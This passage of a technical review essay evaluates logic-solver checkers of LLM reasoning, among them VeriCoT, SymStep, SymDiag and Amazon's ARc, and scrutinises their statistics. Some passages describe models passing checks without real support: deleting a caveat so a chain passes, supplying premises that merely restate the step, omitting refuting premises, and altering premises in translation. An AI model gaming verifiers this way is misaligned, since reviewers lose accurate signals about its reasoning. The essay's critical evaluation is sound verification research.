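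They set aside 10% of the case files for testing, which makes 39, but they don't state this number or say whether the results come only from these files. There are 2,450 bundles of questions in total, so the test files may contain about 245. Bundles from the same case file share its premises, so they are not independent tests. If the 39 files are the effective sample, a score of 91% has a margin of error of about nine points. The jump from 52% to 84% is too large for chance to explain. The three-point benefit of showing the core amounts to about one case file, so it may not be real. The evidence for repair is stronger because it improved all five models by six to eight points each, although they all answered the same questions.

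DeepSeek-R1's starting scores also differ within the paper. In the comparison of five models, 80% of its direct answers were correct and 56% of its sets were consistent. In the lighter test of all eight models, the figures were 68% and 62%. Salla and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they give detailed results for only two models in the lighter test.

### Consistent sets with wrong answers

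With repair, 94% of DeepSeek-R1's sets were consistent, but 15% of its answers were still wrong. Even if the wrong answers were concentrated in as few sets as possible, only about 85% of the sets could be entirely correct, so at least 9% were consistent but contained a mistake. The true share is probably much higher, because if mistakes fell at random, only about 44% of five-question sets would be free of them.

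A satisfiability test always detects the mistake when the model labels a statement "entailed" but the premises contradict it. If the premises leave the statement open, as with Ben, the test detects a wrong "contradicted" label only when it conflicts with another answer. The test never detects an "unknown" label on a statement that the premises entail.

A solver with an accurate translation of the premises and the question could work out the correct label itself and so catch all these mistakes. Salla and colleagues used solvers to confirm the labels of their 50 sampled files, but their checker tests only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. A developer who has a full translation would do better to use the solver's answer. Checking for joint consistency makes more sense when the translation leaves out information that the model can still find in the text.

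The solver is also the only part of the check that is independent of the model, which answers the questions, extracts the commitments and proposes the repairs. The extraction prompt includes the model's reasoning, so if the model misreads the premises, the extracted commitment can repeat the mistake. Salla and colleagues report that between 91% and 95% of the extracted commitments were accurate, depending on the type of case file.

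High accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but stayed consistent across logically equivalent or negated versions in only 60.3% of cases. More reasoning effort raised consistency to 85.4%.

In open conversation, an answer can also contradict a commitment in the record. A scheduling assistant might confirm that Bob is not free on Tuesday and later book him for that day. The record is still satisfiable, so a checker that tests only the record will miss the mistake. Kawada studied this with 816 scheduling, seating and logic puzzles in which a user adds constraints over four to ten turns. The system tested the record for contradictions, compared each answer with the record, and gave the model up to two chances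 to correct a failure. This improved accuracy for all four models, but the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b still fell from 93% on the first turn to 40% on the tenth.

Between 98% and 100% of the remaining errors were answers that violated a satisfiable record. This is partly because Kawada designed the puzzles so that the user's constraints could always be met, which meant an accurate record would never contain a contradiction. Testing the record alone would still have missed nearly all these errors. Detecting them was often not enough to fix them. Only 4% of the answers flagged for violating the record were correct after repair for Qwen3-8B, and 33% for gpt-oss-20b. The feedback did not identify which constraints the answer broke, and Kawada proposes adding this.

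## Translating each reasoning step into logic: VeriCoT

Dana does get into the museum free, so a checker can catch the bad argument for that answer only by testing the reasoning. VeriCoT, which Feng and colleagues developed mostly at Amazon Web Services, does this by translating each step of a chain of thought into logic. Earlier systems such as Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, translated the whole problem at once and had a solver work out the answer.

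### How VeriCoT checks a step

VeriCoT starts once the model has written its whole chain of thought. It keeps a growing set of formulas, which is empty at first, and takes each step through up to five stages:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, using the names and relations it defined for earlier steps. If these are not enough, the model defines new ones and tries again, up to three times.
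2. Z3 tests whether the formulas collected so far entail that the step is false.
3. If they do not, Z3 tests whether they entail that the step is true. If so, VeriCoT adds the step to the set and moves on.
4. If the formulas leave the matter open, the language model looks for missing premises in the question, in any source documents and in common sense. VeriCoT translates these, discards any that conflict with the set, and has Z3 test whether the step now follows.
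5. An LLM judge can then assess the new premises. For a premise from a document, it decides whether the document supports it. For a commonsense premise, it decides whether the premise is acceptable in context.

A step can fail in three ways. The examples come from the museum conversation and assume that the set already contains Dana's age and the rule for under-18s.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
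|---|---|---|
| Untranslatable | The model cannot express the step in the logic that VeriCoT supports, or keeps making syntax errors | "There might be a family discount." |
| Contradiction | The formulas so far entail that the step is false | "Dana pays €12." |
| Ungrounded | The formulas leave the step open, and the model finds no premises that would make it follow | "Omar is a member." |

A chain passes only if every step does. In tests, ungrounded steps were the most common failure. The published algorithm still adds an ungrounded step to the set and continues, so a pass for a later step means little, because that step may rely on the ungrounded one.

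### Charlie's benefits

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about benefits. According to a source document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. The model answers in four steps. In the formulas, ∀ means "for all", ∃ means "there is" and → means "if … then".

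| Step | Formula | New premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | The same formula, from the question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | ∀x, y. age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), from common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | ∀x. (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y. LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x) | The same rule with "< 21" in place of "≤ 18", from the document |
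| Therefore, Charlie qualifies. | Qualifies(charlie) | None |

The commonsense premise is that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the second step follows. The third step follows from the rule in the document, because everyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. The last step requires no new premises.

Feng and colleagues add that if the second step had been "Charlie is at most 15", VeriCoT would report it as inconsistent because it contradicts the commonsense premise. This is a mistake by their own definitions. The premise sets only an upper limit on age, so the formulas allow Charlie to be 14 or 18. "At most 15" is consistent with the formulas but does not follow from them, so the step is ungrounded unless the model supplies a premise to support it. To find a contradiction, VeriCoT would also need a lower limit, such as the premise that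 a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17.

The chain should fail under either label, but the difference matters when a model has to revise it. "Contradiction" means the claim conflicts with something already in the set, while "ungrounded" means only that support is missing.

### How much a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three datasets. ProofWriter has small sets of artificial facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about tax law. The last row of the table follows from the other results.

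| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 400 | 340 | 367 |
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Correct answers among accepted chains (precision) | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers among all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers among rejected chains | 61% | 80% | 79% |

The *verifier gain*, which is precision minus the accuracy of the unfiltered answers, was 18.3 percentage points on ProofWriter, 7.0 on SARA and 2.9 on BioASQ. Only about 86 BioASQ chains passed, so the small difference there between accepted and rejected chains could easily be chance. Only about 56 SARA chains passed, so the difference there could also be chance, though that is less likely. The gain is clear only on ProofWriter, whose sentences are already close to logic.

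VeriCoT also rejected many correct answers. Its recall was 56% on ProofWriter, 26% on BioASQ and about 17% on SARA. Some of these rejections may be right, because a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. In others, VeriCoT may have failed to translate a step or find a premise. Feng and colleagues scored VeriCoT by whether the final answers were correct, so their figures do not separate the two kinds of rejection.

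The VeriCoT paper compares the system with three other methods. Explanation-Refiner, an earlier system that uses a theorem prover to check and improve explanations, passed 14.8% of ProofWriter chains, 1.5% of BioASQ chains and 6.8% of SARA chains. A simpler method that splits up the reasoning and writes the formulas in one go passed 10.0%, 5.9% and 4.8%. VeriCoT without premise generation passed 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. The full VeriCoT system accepts far more chains than these methods, but it is not always more precise. The simpler method reached 96.1% precision on ProofWriter and 94.1% on SARA, although the SARA figure is based on fewer than 20 chains.

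None of these baselines is an LLM judge that reads the chain and gives a verdict, so the results do not show that translation into logic improves on asking the model directly. Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025) compared language models with symbolic methods on a dataset of reasoning steps that people had labelled as sound or unsound. The language models detected unsound steps fairly well, and the symbolic methods did worse. VANESSA, which combines the two, came closer to the language models. Sadeddine and Suchanek still argue for transparent methods, and VeriCoT is transparent in that a reader can look through its list of premises and object to one.

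Feng and colleagues ran the checker on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is several generations old by late 2026. A current model would probably translate more steps correctly, but it would also get more answers right without a checker, leaving less for VeriCoT to improve. The figures in the table may therefore not hold for current models.

### Revising a chain until it passes

When a chain fails, VeriCoT can return the formulas, premises and error labels to the model, which then rewrites its reasoning. Feng and colleagues call this self-reflection. It raised the pass rate from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ and from 15.2% to 25.2% on SARA. When the model also received the LLM judge's assessment of the premises, the pass rates were 60.6%, 36.9% and 23.0%.

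In the paper's introduction, Feng and colleagues report average relative gains of 46% in the pass rate and 41% in the share of chains that both pass and have a correct answer. They put the absolute gains at 12.3 and 9.5 percentage points. The 12.3 figure uses the better version on each dataset. The average gain in the pass rate was 11.0 points for the version without the judge and 11.6 for the version with it.

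Accuracy hardly changed. Without the judge, it fell by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. Because the model revised only chains that had failed, the accuracy of the newly accepted ones can be calculated. On ProofWriter, about 78% had correct answers, compared with 94% of the chains that passed the first time and 76% of all the original answers. Passing after revision was therefore much weaker evidence of a correct answer than passing the first time.

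Two of Feng and colleagues' examples suggest why. In one, the model has to decide whether a section of tax law applies to Alice, who paid Bob for farm work. In one step, it writes that there "might be jurisdictional implications" because Alice is an American employer. VeriCoT cannot translate "might", so the chain fails. The model then deletes the caveat, and the chain passes. The conclusion has no more support than before, and a reader who might have wanted to look into the caveat no longer sees it.

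In the other example, the question is whether connexin hemichannels, pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The model's original chain includes the claim that these channels let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and then the claim that therapeutic macromolecules can pass through them. VeriCoT adds the premise that such macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and Z3 finds the contradiction. The revised chain instead includes the claims that macromolecules can pass through a channel called Cx43 and that Cx43 is a connexin hemichannel.

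This chain passes, but the conflict remains. The formulas include Cx43's limit of 1,000 daltons, the premise that macromolecules weigh more, and the claim that they pass through Cx43. Any macromolecule would have to weigh both more than 1,000 daltons and no more than that, so the formulas are satisfiable only if there are no macromolecules. Since no formula states that macromolecules exist, Z3 correctly reports no contradiction, and VeriCoT accepts the argument about drug delivery even though its formulas can hold only if large drug molecules don't exist.

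Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to select training data for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on about 1,200 chains written by Claude. When they chose the chains at random, the model answered 47.3% of ProofWriter questions and 78.5% of BioASQ questions correctly. When they used only chains that had passed VeriCoT, it answered 51.1% and 79.7% correctly. They then trained the model to prefer passing chains, using about 900 pairs of one passing and one failing chain. This raised the pass rate by an average of 4.3 points, which is the 18% relative gain in their introduction, but changed accuracy by less than a point.

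The 2026 conference version of Feng and colleagues' paper adds a short experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs. Rewarding the model for passing VeriCoT's checks as well as for correct answers gave higher accuracy than rewarding correct answers alone, by 1.0 point on ProofWriter and 1.4 on BioASQ. The training lasted only four steps, so this is at most weak evidence that the extra reward helps.

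### Where the model's judgement comes back in

A language model translates the steps, supplies the premises and judges them, so Z3 guarantees only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the translation or a premise may be wrong. Machine-checked proofs in mathematics have a similar problem when the formal statement differs from the intended one.

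The set of formulas starts empty, so the model chose every premise in it. A premise can even repeat the step it is meant to support. This does no harm in Charlie's first step, because the question states the same facts. But in the example about farm work, one step is that the section of tax law covers all agricultural labour. The model supports this with the premise that the section covers anyone who does agricultural labour, and labels the premise as common sense. Z3 accepts the inference because every statement entails itself, but it does not check whether the statute really covers all such work.

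The LLM judge is meant to catch such premises. It rated 16% of the commonsense premises on SARA unacceptable and 13% of the document premises on BioASQ unsupported by their documents. It also rated about a fifth of all commonsense premises unnecessary. Feng and colleagues name only Claude 3.5 Sonnet for running VeriCoT, so the judge may well overlook the same errors as the model that proposed the premises. The initial pass rates are the same with and without the judge, which suggests that its verdicts guide revisions but do not stop a chain from passing.

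The model can also leave out a premise that would have exposed a mistake. In an example from ProofWriter, one reasoning step is that the mouse eats the tiger and no other animal eats anything. The source text includes the sentence "The rabbit eats the dog", which contradicts this, but the model had not added that fact to the premises, so VeriCoT labelled the step ungrounded rather than contradictory. The step still failed, but a step that contradicts the source could pass if the model added a premise that supports it and left out the one that refutes it.

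Premise generation could even let the bad argument about Dana pass the check. If the model translates only the conclusion, it can then supply Dana's age and the rule for under-18s as supporting premises, and the step passes because of a good argument that the original answer never made.

### Checking claims as the reasoning unfolds

VeriCoT checks a chain of reasoning only after the model has finished it, when an early mistake may already have affected every later step. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim before the model makes the next one. The system is designed mainly for grid puzzles, in which each person has, for example, a different pet and a different colour of house.

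The model makes one claim per turn in a fixed format, such as "Bob, color, Blue". A small program keeps a table of the values still possible for each person. If a claim conflicts with the table, the program rejects it and returns an explanation of the conflict. Otherwise, it updates the table and works out the consequences. For example, once Bob has the blue house and Carol the green one, Alice must have the red one. Because the format is fixed, no model has to translate the claims into logic. A second version, SymStep+G, also gives the model a hint after each accepted claim, naming the undecided entry with the fewest possible values.

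Usmanova and colleagues tested both versions with Claude Haiku, a small model.

| Test | Problems | Chain of thought | SymStep | SymStep+G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own grid puzzles | 14 | 0% | 86% | 100% |
| Grid puzzles from ZebraLogicBench | 35 | 0% | 80% | 97% |
| Scheduling puzzles | 6 | 0% | 83% | 67% |
| Law school admission questions | 15 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Algebra questions | 35 | 89% | 66% | 89% |

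The improvement on grid puzzles is large, but the check seems to have contributed little. In a separate experiment, Usmanova and colleagues ran six puzzles three times each. The model solved 72% of the runs when the program rejected contradictions but gave no hints, and 100% when it gave hints but reported no contradictions. The model never made a contradictory claim when it had hints. It failed some runs without hints because it kept repeating itself without making progress.

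The program also tests for less than VeriCoT does, because it checks only whether a claim is consistent with earlier claims, not whether the puzzle's clues entail it. If the model started by claiming that Alice has a dog in a puzzle where she has a cat, the program would reply that the deduction was correct, and every later claim would then have to be consistent with this mistake.

Some of the hints may give away part of the solution. In an example from Usmanova and colleagues, the program gives the hint that Alice's pet must be a cat when it has accepted only three claims, all about the colours of houses. The program is supposed to work from accepted claims alone, but these three don't rule out any pet. The hint follows only from a clue that links the cat to the red house. The transcript is abridged, so a missing claim might explain this.

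The scores of 0% for chain of thought also look too low. Eighteen of the ZebraLogicBench puzzles have only two houses, and random guessing would solve one or two of those on average. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their software misread the baseline answers of a larger model, Claude Sonnet, because those answers were wordier than Haiku's. The software may also have misread some of Haiku's longer answers. SymStep avoids this problem because its answers come straight from the program's table.

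*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also checks reasoning as it unfolds, but keeps VeriCoT's method of translating steps into logic. Each step gets a combined score for whether its premises are acceptable and consistent and whether its conclusion follows from them. If the score is too low, the model goes back to that step and tries again with feedback. A step that the solver can neither prove nor refute gets partial credit, so some unproven steps can get through.

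On ProofWriter, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 54% to 80% and cut the share of steps that failed the solver's check from 37% to 24%. But with Gemini 2.5 on SARA, the share of failed steps rose from 55% to 68%, and accuracy fell from 77.9% to 77.2%.

Hu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the score separately on SARA. The premise test alone raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 10.7 points, and the inference test alone raised it by 12.9. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 11.0 and 9.6 points. The two tests thus improved the final answers by similar amounts. The inference test increased the share of steps that passed the solver much more, but partly because the system used that same test to choose steps.

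### Two translations of every step

If a model mistranslates a sound step into a well-formed formula, VeriCoT may label the step ungrounded or contradictory. The model then receives feedback faulting reasoning that was correct. In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encode each step twice to try to distinguish bad reasoning from bad translation.

The first encoding follows the text closely. For the second, a language model restates the step more strictly, spelling out any hidden assumptions, and then encodes the restatement. Both encodings are programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. A component called the Self-Auditor compares their facts, constraints and conclusions, and treats a large difference as a sign of mistranslation. It also tries small rewrites that preserve the meaning, such as renaming a variable. If a failure then disappears, it attributes the failure to the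 translation. The remaining steps go through consistency and entailment tests much like VeriCoT's.

A chain passes if all its steps pass in at least one approved encoding. This prevents a single bad translation from causing good reasoning to be rejected, but a flawed chain can also pass if one encoding misses the flaw.

Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 reasoning chains that people had checked, 30 from each of eight datasets covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. SymDiag's overall F1 score for telling sound chains from unsound ones was 70.7, the highest of the methods they compared. The other methods included a panel of LLM judges running on the same model as SymDiag, GPT-OSS-120B, so the result is some evidence that translation into logic adds to what the model can do by reading. The score still leaves room for many mistakes, since a checker that labelled every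 chain unsound would score 66.7 on an evenly split set.

The Self-Auditor returns faulty encodings to the model for correction. Over three rounds, the share of encodings that passed rose from 53.4% to 81.4%. Syntax errors fell from 20.1% to almost nothing, and programs that crashed or otherwise failed to run fell from 5.5% to below 1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting the programs to run, which accounts for about 25 of the 28 percentage points.

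A program that runs but misrepresents the text is harder to catch. Comparing two encodings reveals an error only if they differ, and the same model writes both, so it may make the same mistake twice. Amazon's commercial checker, which also relies on agreement among several translations, has the same problem. Checking for agreement still has some value. When Cui and colleagues removed the Self-Auditor, F1 dropped substantially because SymDiag misclassified more translation errors as reasoning errors.

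## A deployed answer checker: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules, such as an airline's refund policy. It takes its premises from those rules, whereas in VeriCoT a language model chooses the premises that support its own reasoning. The service is part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for AI products. AWS previewed it in December 2024 and made it generally available in August 2025. An, Bayless and colleagues call the service ARc. Their paper, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explains how it works and measures its mistakes.

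ARc first converts a policy document into logical rules, which people can correct before anyone uses them. It then translates each of the chatbot's answers into logic and uses a solver to test the answer against the rules. ARc checks the claims in an answer, whereas VeriCoT checks each step of the reasoning behind it.

### Turning a policy into rules

An and colleagues use an invented admission policy for a park:

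- Regular admission costs $50, and low-season admission costs 75% of that.
- Seniors, meaning people over 65, get 40% off. Anyone who gets a discount also pays a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their final admission with credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells credits in fives. Visitors who use credits get a discount of at most 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

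ARc splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. For example, the low-season rule becomes `(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`, which means that in low season the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee. The model can try to repair any syntax errors. ARc then combines the passages, merging variables that seem to mean the same thing.

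Each variable has a plain-language description, which the second half of the service uses to translate answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a variable for an employee's tenure. If the description is only "How long the employee has worked", the translating model may not convert "2 years" to 24 months.

To help people vet the rules, the service warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules. They can read the rules in simplified English generated from fixed templates, so no language model can change the meaning at this stage. They can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect, or judge whether the policy should allow scenarios that the solver generates. A separate report links each rule to its source sentences.

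Vetting a long document takes a lot of work. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that finds changes to make a policy pass the customer's tests, and another that rewrites variable descriptions to make translations less ambiguous. These tools save effort, but a rule that no test covers can still be wrong.

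### Three translations and a verdict

When the chatbot produces an answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises, P, and a conclusion, C. For "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", P is that the visitor has $50 or more, and C is that the visitor may enter.

A solver then compares the translations by meaning, so "at least $50" and "not less than $50" count as the same. The confidence score of a pair (P, C) is the share of the three translations that entail "if P, then C" without ruling out P. If two models translate the conclusion as "may enter" and the third as "may not enter", the first version scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default, ARc requires a score of 3/3, so it would report an ambiguity.

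If the translations agree, the solver tests the claim against the policy's rules, M. ARc has seven possible verdicts, which it considers in this order:

| Verdict | Condition | Example from the park |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | A reply with hundreds of linked claims |
| Translation ambiguous | The confidence score is below the threshold | "They get the discount", when it is unclear who "they" are |
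| No translations | The policy has no variables for the content | "The park has a lovely lake." |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P: the rules contradict the premises | "I used credits and got 40% off." |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C: the rules and premises entail that the conclusion is false | "Low-season admission is $50 before discounts." |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C: the rules and premises entail the conclusion | "Low-season admission is $37.50 before discounts." |
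| Satisfiable | M ∧ P entails neither C nor ¬C | "No, $35.40 is not enough", for the visitor discussed below |

ARc has to rule out "Impossible" before it can return "Valid", because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. "Satisfiable" has a narrower meaning here than usual, covering only claims that the rules neither prove nor contradict. Each claim in an answer gets its own verdict, and the overall result is the worst of them.

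According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, ARc only returns findings and does not block anything, so the customer's own software has to decide what to do with them. ARc can check only a complete answer, so a chatbot cannot show its text as it writes. An and colleagues put the average delay for a check at 5 to 15 seconds.

A "valid" result covers only the parts of an answer that ARc has translated. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might pass if the policy has no variable for fake notes. The bad argument about Dana could pass in the same way, because a museum's policy is unlikely to have a variable for how often someone visits. ARc lists the phrases it could not translate, so a cautious customer could hold back any answer that contains one.

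### A visit for $35.40

In An and colleagues' main example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit the park in the low season. The chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough." The calculation depends on whether the visitor buys credits.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
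| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of credits | None | $9.00 |
| Remaining cash payment | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Using credits reduces the discount, so buying only five or ten makes the visit more expensive. Fifteen credits cost $9 and pay for $15 of the admission, and that $6 saving just makes up for the smaller discount. The visitor can't use 20 because $20 is more than half of $38.125.

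The chatbot's "No" therefore doesn't follow from the policy. ARc labels it "Satisfiable" and returns two scenarios, one in which the visitor buys 15 credits and gets in, and one in which they buy none and don't get in. When An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the answer, both accepted it. Both responses mentioned that credits would reduce the discount, but included no calculation to support the assumption that they would not help.

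A person might simply call the answer wrong, since the visitor can buy credits. The verdict also depends on how the model translates the tax rule. If "final expense" meant the full admission fee of $38.125, the tax would be about $3.81 and the visit would cost $35.94 with credits, so the chatbot's answer would be right. Someone who knows what the park intends has to choose between the two readings.

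### The main test

An and colleagues tested ARc on ConditionalQA, a dataset of questions about documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They used 377 valid answers and 186 that were not valid. They made 172 of the answers that were not valid by altering valid ones, for instance by removing a condition or changing "yes" to "no". The other 14 belong to questions that the documents do not answer. Because translations vary between runs, they ran ARc three times on each of the 563 answers, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the extracted rules beforehand.

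| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

The three main results follow from these counts:

- *Soundness rate*: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%
- *Precision*: 169/179 = 94.4%
- *Recall*: 169/1,131 = 14.9%

An and colleagues devised the soundness rate, which is one minus the share of all decisions that were false approvals. They chose it because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely any given request is to end in a false approval. Someone reading an approved answer instead needs to know the precision, the share of approvals that were correct, which was about 17 in 18.

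A checker can raise its soundness rate by approving fewer answers. One that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved a random 3% of these answers would score about 99%, the target An and colleagues set. The rate also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If 99% of its answers were correct, a checker that approved them all would score 99%. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can score well on this measure by abstaining, and they use recall to complement it.

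Precision also depends on the chatbot. If 5% of its answers were not valid, instead of a third as in the test, about one approval in 160 would be wrong, assuming the checker still approved the same shares of valid and non-valid answers.

Ten false approvals are too few for a precise estimate. Even if all 1,689 decisions were independent, the margin of error would extend down to just below 99%. The true margin is wider, because the three decisions about each item are likely to be alike.

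### Other checkers on the same questions

An and colleagues ran other checkers on the same items, including LLM judges and the older system LINC. They also tested SelfCheckGPT, which has a model answer the question several more times and looks for disagreements with the original.

| Checker | Correct approvals | False approvals | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
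| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| ARc, single translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three LLM judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One LLM judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

With a single translation, ARc did about as well as the panel of three judges, so using a solver did not by itself make it more reliable than the panel. Requiring three translations to agree reduced false approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct approvals by 148, about nine for every false approval it prevented.

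LINC wrongly approved only one answer, but it failed to translate the question and answer in 696 of the 1,689 cases. SelfCheckGPT approved most of the valid answers and about a fifth of the others.

The best choice depends on how much harm a false approval does. Suppose that each correct approval saves one human review, and each false approval cancels the benefit of *r* saved reviews. A checker's value is then its correct approvals minus *r* times its false approvals. Of the checkers in the table, SelfCheckGPT has the highest value when *r* is below about 5, the judge with extended thinking between 5 and 11, and LINC above 11. ARc is never the best, although it comes close when *r* is around 11. LINC's lead is uncertain because two or three more false approvals would remove much of it. An and colleagues write that false approvals are "far more costly" than false rejections in safety-critical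 fields, but they do not estimate the ratio.

### Low recall and revised answers

An and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that an unapproved answer is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or a person can take over. In the main test, however, ARc approved only about 11% of answers, so about 89% would have needed one or the other. An and colleagues also argue that a soundness rate of 99.4% makes approvals trustworthy enough to reduce human review. Precision is the better guide for that decision, because the answers that people stop reviewing would be the ones ARc has approved. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) calls sacrificing recall a "significant pitfall" and also criticizes the burden of vetting complex policies.

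The calculation in the previous section leaves out ARc's feedback, which can help a chatbot improve its answers. An and colleagues tested this with human-vetted policies from six businesses. ARc approved 9% of the answers at first and 46% after three rounds of revision. Most of the improvement came from "Satisfiable" answers, for which the two scenarios often show the missing condition. In the park example, the chatbot could change its answer to "Yes, if you buy 15 credits."

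An answer's chance of becoming "Valid" depended on its first verdict. Within five rounds, 83% of "Invalid" answers and 69% of "Satisfiable" ones became "Valid", compared with 40% of those that ARc could not translate, 25% of the ambiguous ones and none of the "Impossible" ones. An and colleagues found that revising the policy was more effective when answers were ambiguous or untranslatable.

ARc itself decided which revised answers passed, and An and colleagues do not report how many were correct. That omission matters because VeriCoT's approvals were much less reliable after revision. In a second experiment, on the ConditionalQA items, ARc's approvals rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after up to ten rounds. Human annotators had marked 14 of the questions as unanswerable. ARc approved an answer to one of them, a panel of LLM judges that revised answers with its own feedback approved answers to nine,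 and three other methods approved answers to all 14. ARc was therefore much less likely than the other methods to approve an unsupported answer, though 14 questions is a small sample.

Two of the other methods, the panel and FACTS Grounding, also judged the answers revised with ARc. Going by the published soundness rates, the panel rejected about 43% of the answers ARc had approved, and FACTS Grounding rejected about 26%. In the main test, the panel rejected 68% of valid answers and FACTS Grounding 29%, so they might have rejected this many even if every answer had been right.

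### Vetting an airline's refund policy

In a small study of Ryanair's refund policy, An and colleagues compared ARc's rules before and after people had corrected them. The corrections took several hours of work. One conflict came from these two rules:

1. If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
2. If the airline denied the passenger boarding, there is a refund.

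The second rule is an exception to the first, but it appears in a different part of the document, and the language model had not connected them. For a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated, the rules imply both that a refund is due and that none is due. ARc therefore labelled a correct answer about such a passenger "Impossible" and returned the two rules. Adding the exception to the first rule resolves the conflict.

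Other problems required a decision about what the policy meant, because comparing translations could not resolve them. For example, the policy offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim one.

The test had 62 items, 44 of them valid.

| | Correct approvals | False approvals | Soundness rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
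| Before vetting | 11 | 2 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
| After vetting | 20 | 0 | 100% | 45.5% |

The rise in recall is encouraging. The fall in false approvals is weaker evidence, because the test had only 18 items that were not valid. A checker that wrongly approved 10% of such items would have about a 15% chance of approving none of the 18. The people who corrected the rules also ran some of the tests while they worked, and kept only about a third of the tests separate. An and colleagues put the share of wrong answers that ARc approved before vetting at 8.7%, but two of the 18 is 11.1%.

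### When the translations agree on a mistake

All three translating models use the same policy rules, so their agreement is not evidence that the rules are right. Their translations can also share a mistake, as SymDiag's two encodings can. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), a study of two models on 303 logic problems, concludes that translations into logic are hard to verify independently. The study's LLM judge missed some translations in which a model had changed the premises, and the paper warns that unfaithful translations can also produce correct answers.

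Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a different test and try it on Texas laws. A model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a formal tool checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, the system tries to find and repair the faulty step. But the test can miss a mistake in the first translation. If the model turns "over 65" into "65 or older", the English version will repeat the mistake, and the second logical version will match the first.

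An and colleagues also note that tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions make policies hard to translate without human help. They warn that their altered test answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. A chatbot might, for example, get a condition slightly wrong, which could be harder to detect than a "yes" changed to "no".

### Amazon's public claims

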